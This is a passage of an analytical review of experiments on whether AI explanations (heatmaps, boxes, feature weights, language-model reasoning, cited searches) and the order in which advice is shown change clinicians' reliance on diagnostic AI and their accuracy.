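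| Explanation | Correct diagnoses with right advice | Correct diagnoses with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference was not significant, though the researchers acknowledge they may have had too few such cases to detect an effect. With either explanation, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy comes to about 75% with boxes and 70% with typical examples, so physicians who saw the boxes did about as well as they would have by accepting all the advice.

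Physicians also spent about as long on wrong advice as on right advice, at 19 to 20 seconds with boxes and 23 to 24 with examples. A measure of "reliance without verification", which combined agreement and speed, was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. This fits the reassurance account, but physicians may also have decided faster with boxes because boxes are easy to check, and the experiment had no group without explanations. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two displays, although their behaviour did.

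A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a biased model. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

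Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of signs of lung disease, a clue that should help clinicians spot an error. In an example from Michigan Engineering, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the highlighted features were outside the lungs. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

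The result counts against the idea that showing clinicians a model's reasoning is enough to protect them. It does not support the reassurance account either, since heatmaps did not measurably increase the harm from the biased model. With that model, the estimated benefit of heatmaps was 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced it slightly further.

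Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the standard model's benefit would outweigh the biased model's harm as long as bias affected fewer than about 20% of patients when clinicians saw no heatmaps, or 33% when they did. The estimates are too uncertain to treat the difference between these thresholds as real, but they show that a biased model can cancel the benefit of an accurate one even if bias affects only a minority of patients.

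### Doses and measurements

Explanations have had little measurable effect on doses in intensive care. In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, doctors saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, doses labelled as an AI suggestion, or the same AI doses with feature weights. The table shows how far prescriptions differed, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw no extra information.

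| Information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with feature weights | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI doses influenced prescriptions, but adding the feature weights made no significant difference. Doctors took about 80 seconds to decide with or without the weights. Those who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely. The researchers suggest that the AI doses alone may already have had as much influence as they could, or that the feature weights were too basic to persuade anyone. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Because sepsis has no agreed correct dose, the experiment could not show whether the doctors were right to ignore the explanations.

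In the later eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues looked for signs that doctors use explanations to check bad advice. They analysed recordings of 19 intensive care physicians treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. Each physician wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A screen showed recommended doses, some safe and some unsafe, beside four explanations: similar training examples, feature weights, estimated mortality and the model's relative scores for different treatments.

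Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on each explanation averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size, and physicians may look at an explanation without using it.

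In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which appears to use the same simulation, 38 physicians said they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine had been about to carry them out. They told good advice from bad much better than participants did in the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and typical examples. Explanations are unlikely to be the main reason, because the unsafe doses were extreme and the researchers had chosen them so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. Physicians were more likely to want a second opinion after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%), but they did not spend significantly more time re-examining the patient's chart or monitor.

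*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found that explanations added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but only the first increase was significant.

The average can hide large differences between clinicians. In the gestational-age study, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from 65 images, first without AI, then with the model's estimates, and then with explanations that combined similar cases and heatmaps. The stages were at least a day apart.

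| | No AI | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

Adding explanations increased confidence slightly but significantly. It did not significantly change accuracy, trust or agreement. The researchers also measured reliance by how far clinicians moved towards the model's estimate:

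weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

A clinician who first says 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23 has moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference. Confidence may have risen simply because participants were doing the task for the third time.

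With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians generally benefited from relying on it. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days; they wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This clinician did worse because they relied on the model too little, whereas most warnings about explanations concern relying on it too much.

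Neither experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would benefit. The study had only ten participants, so it had little chance of finding such a predictor, and some of the smaller changes may have been random.

### Testing the reasons for the mixed results

Part of the disagreement may come from how often the advice was right. Jackson and colleagues found five studies in which explanations improved performance and three in which explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong. Two studies are in both groups, as we would expect if explanations reassured users and the tools were mostly accurate. The evidence is not strong, because one of the two appears to be the experiment with boxes and typical examples, where the difference for wrong advice was not significant. Still, the same explanation could help or harm performance in a study depending on how many wrong answers the researchers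 included.

The review found equally mixed results for attitudes. Trust and related attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and did not change in three. In two of the studies where they fell, the explanations accompanied wrong advice, so the fall was desirable and could be a sign that the explanations worked.

There is only weak evidence that expertise explains the differences, though it is a popular explanation. In the study of annotated X-rays, the benefit was statistically significant for non-radiologists but not for radiologists. That does not establish that the groups differ, and the two benefits were only about two points apart. In the experiment with boxes and typical examples, expertise mattered only in combination with the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists if the stated confidence was high and radiologists if it was low. Among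 the intensive care doctors, experience had no clear relationship with how closely they followed the AI.

Task difficulty matters partly because clinicians who already do well have little room to improve. Gaube and colleagues found that annotations seemed to help even radiologists with the hardest case. But in the gestational-age task, explanations had no significant average effect even though there was plenty of room for improvement. Explanations have more opportunity to help on a hard task, but they may still lack useful information.

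How easily clinicians can check an explanation fits more of the results. A box around a possible rib fracture shows a physician where to look to see whether the bone is broken. When the advice correctly identified a rib fracture in the 2022 experiment, 64% of physicians who saw a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. A list of feature weights for a vasopressor dose is much harder to check, because the doctor would need to know how much each feature ought to count. The Michigan heatmaps fell in between. Clinicians could easily see that a highlight lay outside the lungs, but had to work out what this implied about the model.

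Even a box that is easy to check can only mark something the model has detected. In one case the simulated AI wrongly classified an X-ray as normal, and only 10 of 48 physicians found the hernia it had missed. To catch such an error, a physician has to search the whole image, as if there were no AI. None of these experiments varied only how much effort checking took, so this reason remains plausible but untested.

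The quality of an explanation is harder to assess, because it can be faithful to the model without making sense to a clinician. None of the participants in the gestational-age study had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring parts of the fetus, so explanations based on visual resemblance to other images did not match how they work. One participant called the explanations "very confusing".

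Nagendran and colleagues point out that AI may be useful because it finds patterns clinicians do not normally see, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern is likely to seem implausible to them. Designers could make the explanation more familiar, but this could increase trust without showing more accurately how the model works. The 2022 experiment avoided this conflict because expert radiologists drew its boxes to imitate a high-performing AI. Explanations computed from a real model may be less clear and less accurate.

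### When two methods explain one prediction differently

Two methods can give different explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of deterioration when a patient's vital signs are normal, and 40% when the pulse, the breathing rate or both are high. For a patient with both high, one method removes each factor in turn. Removing either leaves the risk at 40%, so both factors get a weight of zero. Another method starts from normal values and adds the factors one at a time. The first factor added accounts for the whole 30-point increase, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor 15 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing a single factor, while the second divides the total increase between the factors.

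In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed disagreements between two explanation methods to seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. The AI tool warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient might deteriorate, and displayed the three main factors behind each prediction. For one patient, the main factor under one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

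The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the prediction was accurate. They expected to examine the patient anyway, and some noted that different evidence can lead to the same decision. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Others were less comfortable with explanations that did not fit the case. One senior doctor said that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain".

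These opinions concerned two cases in which the prediction was right, so they do not show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. They are also hard to reconcile with the theory that clinicians use explanations to detect errors. A clinician who accepts an alert whatever reasons accompany it is using those reasons, at most, to decide what to examine first. That can still be valuable at the bedside, but the clinician then has to find out from the examination, rather than the explanation, whether the alert was wrong.

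## Written explanations from language models

Feature weights and heatmaps leave clinicians to work out what a number or a coloured region means for the patient. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can put the reasons into sentences instead. It might write that a mass in the eye and tumours in the liver suggest a melanoma that has spread. A doctor can check each part of that sentence against the scans, the patient's history and medical knowledge.

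A language model can also write as fluent an explanation for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, and the explanation may not reflect how the tool arrived at its answer. Two experiments with physicians had conflicting results on whether such explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that primary care physicians gained most from a prediction without an explanation.

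### How much a convincing explanation should count

A convincing explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if wrong diagnoses usually come with less convincing explanations. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and always gives a fluent explanation. A layperson and a specialist both find the explanation convincing for 90% of right diagnoses, but the layperson also finds it convincing for 80% of wrong ones, compared with only 30% for the specialist.

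| Reader | Chance the tool is right if the text convinces | Chance the tool is right if it does not | Accuracy if the reader follows only convincing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 82% | 67% | 76% |
| Specialist | 92% | 36% | 86% |

The last column comes from the accuracy formula for a decision with two possible answers. The specialist is more accurate than the tool because they can use the text to decide when to reject its advice. The layperson is less accurate than the tool because the advice is right two thirds of the time even when the explanation is unconvincing. Reading the text should barely change the layperson's confidence, so a layperson who feels much surer afterwards has overestimated how much evidence it provides.

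### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, which produced 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the image challenge that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for teaching. Each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis without seeing any answer options. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

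- **No support** (24 radiologists).
- **Diagnosis alone** (24), a single best guess with little or no explanation.
- **List of five** (30), the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** (23), one diagnosis with a detailed account of the findings that support it.

All the advice came from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and the researchers did not correct its errors. That version was 21 months old when the radiologists took part in late 2025.

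Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no support, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis alone, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list of diagnoses. In the table, the rates of following advice are ranges because the researchers reported cases with right and wrong explanations separately. For the list, following the advice means giving its first diagnosis.

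| Format | Model's own accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

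Spitzer and colleagues conclude that an explanation of the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often when they saw a list of five diagnoses as when they saw the reasoning, which fits this conclusion. However, the conclusion does not fit the comparison with the diagnosis alone, where the rates were almost the same.

The instruction to reason step by step also changed the model's answers, which confounds the comparison. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases with that format and 15 with the diagnosis alone, a difference of one case, or 5% of the test.

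The published percentages make it possible to estimate how much this mattered. They imply that radiologists followed right advice 92.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 88.9% with the diagnosis alone. Multiplying by the model's accuracy gives the share of all cases in which a radiologist followed right advice:

- step-by-step reasoning: 0.80 × 0.924 = 0.739
- diagnosis alone: 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667

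Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone. About 4.4 of those points would have appeared even if both groups had followed right advice equally often, because the model was right in one more case with the reasoning. The other 2.8 came from radiologists following right advice more often when they saw the reasoning. Discrimination between right and wrong advice was about 62 points with the reasoning and 61 without it, so the reasoning improved accuracy without making radiologists noticeably better at telling the two apart.

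Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the confound in two ways. First, they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Second, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, and the advantage disappeared. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% with no support.

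The percentages in the second analysis are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that the model was probably right in all of them. If so, the analysis shows that the format made little difference in easy cases that the model diagnosed correctly, but not whether reasoning helps physicians reject a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also point out that the analysis excludes the cases where support could have helped most.

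Even the "diagnosis alone" averaged 63 words and often included a brief rationale. Step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and the list 209, so over-reliance was highest with the longest text. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses gives an illusion of completeness, which discourages physicians from thinking of a sixth. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 13 cases, second in three, and never lower.

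Errors in the explanation had little effect on what radiologists did. When the advice included step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. They may have judged the diagnosis without reading the explanation closely. Radiologists in all three groups that received advice found it about equally helpful, regardless of its format.

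### Skin photographs, lay people and primary care physicians

Xu and colleagues separated the prediction from the explanation. Image-recognition models made the predictions, and participants saw one of four displays: the prediction with the model's confidence, a heatmap, similar images, or written reasons. A March 2024 version of GPT-4V, the form of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the reasons. Because the text could not change the prediction, the comparison avoids the main confound in the radiology experiment.

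In the first study, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how many percentage points participants' accuracy changed once they had AI help.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
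| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these changes show directly how far people moved towards the advice. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons increased agreement with right advice by 4.8 points and with wrong advice by 6.5 points. This is consistent with explanations reassuring people without exposing errors. Written reasons did better overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, a bare prediction would be better for any tool that is right less than about 58% of the time.

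In one of the wrong predictions, for example, the model classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat asymmetrical, so the sentence was hard for a layperson to fault. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely invented signs and more often relied on real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

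Lay people were also poor judges of the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people still gained more from written explanations than from heatmaps or similar images.

The second study gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs with no patient history and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and seeing written reasons raised it by 17.7 points. Similar images raised it by about 21 points and heatmaps by about 19.

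The 8.1-point difference between written reasons and the bare prediction was not significant (p = 0.268). Its interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so written reasons might have been anything from much worse to slightly better than the bare prediction.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) repeats the published gains of 25.8 and 17.7 points and notes that the difference was not significant. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages but sounds more certain than the evidence allows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed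 Patient* quotes the study's best-known figures, a gain of about 13 points and a loss of about 21. Both figures describe lay people and should not be applied to doctors.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays. Lay people lost 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, but the physicians started at around 11.5% accuracy, so they could not lose that much. Accuracy also misses much of the over-reliance in an open-ended task. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Spitzer and colleagues counted how often physicians gave the model's wrong diagnosis as their own, which is a better test.

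To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Students were more likely than physicians to be deferential (p = 0.037), as were people who knew less about skin disease. This supports the idea that expertise protects against deference, but the definition partly measures skill. Someone who cannot recognise a disease without help will fail every case where the AI is wrong, and so count as deferential even if they never copy its wrong answer.

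Written reasons appeared to help physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer in line with their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.494 with written reasons and 0.084 with no AI, a significant difference (p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays. But for lay people, written reasons worsened the match when the AI was wrong.

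The reported p-value for the correlation of 0.494 between accuracy and confidence fits a sample of about 26, which suggests that each data point was one physician, not one decision. If so, the result means that more accurate physicians were also more confident. It does not show that individual physicians knew which of their own diagnoses to doubt, or that the text taught them when to be cautious.

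### When the text comes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. In half of the design, participants gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their answer. In the other half, they saw the output with the photograph from the start, then gave a second answer with the output hidden. Every participant had two rounds, so the groups made the same number of decisions.

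Whether the AI's advice came first made no significant difference to final accuracy for physicians (p = 0.572) or lay people (p = 0.650), but it may have affected deference. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share who deferred fully was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first, the largest rise for any display. Among lay people, the rise averaged 8.4 points across displays and was not significant.

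Xu and colleagues take the physicians' result as a warning that text can cause anchoring even in people who otherwise resist errors. The evidence is weak. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, so each group had about 19 people and a 19-point rise is about four physicians. The main text gives no significance test for the rise. Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents the result as showing where physicians are vulnerable, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

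### Why the two experiments disagree about physicians

Much of the disagreement comes from the model's accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues compared different answers as well as different explanations, while Xu and colleagues compared explanations of the same predictions. Without the extra case that GPT-4 got right, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over the diagnosis alone shrinks from 7.2 points to about 2.8. That is within the interval Xu and colleagues found for written reasons, so the two results may not conflict.

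If there is a real difference, several features of the experiments could explain it.

| | Radiology experiment | Dermatology experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Radiologists reading scans, with 13.6 years' experience on average | Primary care physicians judging skin disease, with 6 years' experience on average |
| Information about the patient | Images and a short clinical description | One photograph |
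| Source of the text | The model that made the diagnosis | A second model that received the diagnosis |
| Form of the text | About 190 words that worked through the findings | Short bullet points |
| Comparison | A diagnosis, often with a brief rationale | A prediction with the model's confidence |

Expertise in the task is probably the most important of these. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch a bad explanation because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. This describes the radiologists better than the primary care physicians, whose unaided accuracy was 11.5%. Most of the primary care physicians had the wrong diagnosis in mind or none, so they had little to check the text against. Specialists may be able to use explanations of skin lesions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists did slightly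 better with explanations than with predictions alone (82.7% against 79.9%), although a language model did not write those explanations.

Written explanations also help less when clinicians have little information to check them against. A radiologist could compare the model's reasoning with the patient's age, symptoms and history as well as the scan, while a physician with one photograph could only look again at the same patch of skin. GPT-4V was also instructed to give reasons that were "as concise and short as possible", which left little room to mention findings that suggested a different diagnosis.

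Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by showing specialists and generalists the same correct and incorrect diagnoses, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counting how often each group adopted the correct and incorrect ones.

Both results are also hard to apply to current tools because the experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024, which OpenAI has since replaced with far more capable models. Clinicians who agree with a more accurate model will be right more often. But that model may also write better arguments for its remaining errors, and specialists who could spot GPT-4's mistakes might miss these errors.

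### Whether the text reflects how the tool reached its answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. The written reasons that participants read in the dermatology study could not be faithful to the prediction, because GPT-4V wrote them with no information about how another model had processed the image to make that prediction. GPT-4V received a photograph and the other model's label, and was told to explain "the reason for this diagnosis" whether the label was right or wrong.

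This matters most when a model uses a bad shortcut. In the Michigan experiment, the heatmaps on the X-rays gave a clue that one model was diagnosing pneumonia from patients' age. A language model given the label "pneumonia" and the same X-ray would probably describe the lungs. Its explanation would look more sensible than the heatmap but give no sign of the bias.

Because one model produced both the diagnosis and the reasons in the radiology experiment, the text was more likely to be faithful. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so reasons can influence the diagnosis only if they come before it. Spitzer and colleagues intended the reasoning to lead to the diagnosis. But in the example they print, the model names the diagnosis in its first sentence and then gives six reasons, so those reasons did not produce its initial answer.

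In the example, a 59-year-old woman had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in the liver and elsewhere. The model correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread. One of its six reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation" but gives no laboratory result. It mentions only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. A careful radiologist could notice that nothing had been confirmed and still agree with the diagnosis, because the other findings support it.

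An unfaithful explanation can therefore still be useful, because a clinician can check its statements about the patient without knowing how the model works. But the clinician cannot judge from the text whether the model's method is sound, or whether it will work for the next patient. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision and, when they are, give little help in verifying its reasoning.

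Step-by-step text may even remove a warning sign, a mismatch between the diagnosis and its explanation. With the other two formats, GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, and radiologists followed those diagnoses somewhat less often than wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations (25.0% against 30.6% for the diagnosis alone, and 63.3% against 80.0% for the list). With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with a matching wrong explanation. The numbers are too small to show that the mismatch alerted anyone, but a diagnosis and its explanation can clearly agree and both be wrong.

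### Visible searches and citations

Written reasons are easier to verify when the display shows what the tool did as well as what it wrote. Agentic models can use other software, such as a literature search, a clinical calculator or an image-analysis program. If the display includes a guideline that the model found, the physician can read it.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, tested how physicians respond to language models' written reasoning. In June 2025, they gave 315 cases with images, mostly from examinations and textbooks, to three OpenAI systems: o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. Three physicians, who did not know which system was which, judged the reasoning and ranked the final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

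In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The model with tools also started with adenosine, but it then searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil, the reference answer. Unlike an ordinary written rationale, the search gave physicians a source outside the model that they could check.

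The physicians judged the reasoning of the model with tools more trustworthy in 84.1% of cases. They ranked its answer first in 48.9% of cases, compared with 32.1% for o3 without tools and 19.0% for GPT-4o. When they preferred its reasoning, the most common reason was that it cited an article or guideline (44.9%). When they did not, they most often complained that the reasoning was circular and too long (42.0%), and next most often that the model had misapplied the evidence it found (30.0%).

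The study is weaker evidence about reliance. Yan and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first, which happened for 23.9% of the wrong answers from the model with tools and 27.4% of those from the model without them. The difference could be due to chance. Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, so ranking an answer first does not mean they would have acted on it. They also never made a decision of their own that the advice could change.

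Trust may also have been higher because the answers were better. The model with tools was right in 34.9% of cases, and the reported error counts imply that the model without tools was right in about 22%. To find out whether visible searches increase trust by themselves, researchers would have to show the same answers with and without the search record. Yan and colleagues note that even a complete record does not show why the model chose to run a particular search. They used o3 partly because newer models no longer showed users enough of their steps.

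In *Pre-Existing Attitudes Toward AI as a Predictor of Clinician Trust*, Frank, Stevens and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the display. They randomly assigned 220 clinicians, students and trainees to see diagnostic advice with no supporting information, with a numerical confidence score, or with a written explanation and a citation. Participants diagnosed six written cases, saw the advice and updated their diagnoses, then completed a trust questionnaire.

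Participants' trust did not depend on which display they saw. It was more closely related to the attitudes towards AI they reported at the start, with a correlation of 0.45 for overall trust and 0.33 for trust in this application. Prior attitudes thus accounted for about 11% of the differences in trust in the application, though some of that could be because the two questionnaires had similar questions. The result does not show whether the citations improved diagnoses.

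The physicians in the agentic study valued citations, while those in the randomised experiment did not trust the tool more when it provided them. This may be because the researchers asked in different ways. Physicians who compare two pieces of reasoning side by side can see that only one cites a guideline. A clinician who uses a single tool can't make that comparison, and may judge the tool mainly by their existing opinion of AI.

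## Showing advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

A tool can show its advice alongside the patient's data, or withhold it until the clinician has recorded a judgement. Developers can change this order without changing the model, the wording or the explanation. Xu and colleagues recommended that clinicians record their judgement first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in their dermatology study.

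When advice comes first, clinicians can anchor on the tool's answer. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before opening the X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia and stop after finding some. Clinicians who judge first can anchor on their own answer instead. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, describes both effects. People who have already written an answer can compare the advice with it, which may help them notice bad advice, but their commitment to that answer may also lead them to reject good advice.

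Having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the advice should therefore make them less likely to follow both wrong and right advice. As with softer wording, whether accuracy improves depends on how selective they become about which advice they follow.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. Doctors used it before AI, through checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice by having users commit to an answer, wait, or ask for the advice before seeing it.

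They tested this on 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared at once. The three forcing designs had people either answer first and then revise if they wished, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

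| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so this loss nearly cancelled the gain on the rest. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by two to three percentage points. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making a decision before seeing the advice works better than having to wait for the advice or ask for it.

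Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the more protective designs less. Their evidence is mostly a correlation: people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. Trusting people may follow more wrong advice whatever the design, so this does not prove that forcing made the tool unpopular. Average trust (3.91 out of 5 with immediate advice and 3.72 with forcing) and average preference (3.78 and 3.62) did not differ significantly, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

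### Order and accuracy among clinicians

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start. The other eight saw them only after giving provisional answers, which they could then change.

The AI flagged any finding it rated with at least 60% confidence. Radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings when they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% when they made their own judgement first. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, which counted as significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.1.

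The evidence of anchoring is clearer around the 60% threshold. The AI's confidence differs little between findings just below and just above it, but only those above it carry a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above, a difference of 28 percentage points. Among those who made their own judgement first, the difference was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. The flag itself therefore had more influence when radiologists saw it from the start.

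For the findings with the most reliable reference answers, judging before seeing the AI's advice lowered clinicians' accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. These differences are small and uncertain. Even if they are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than two thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings.

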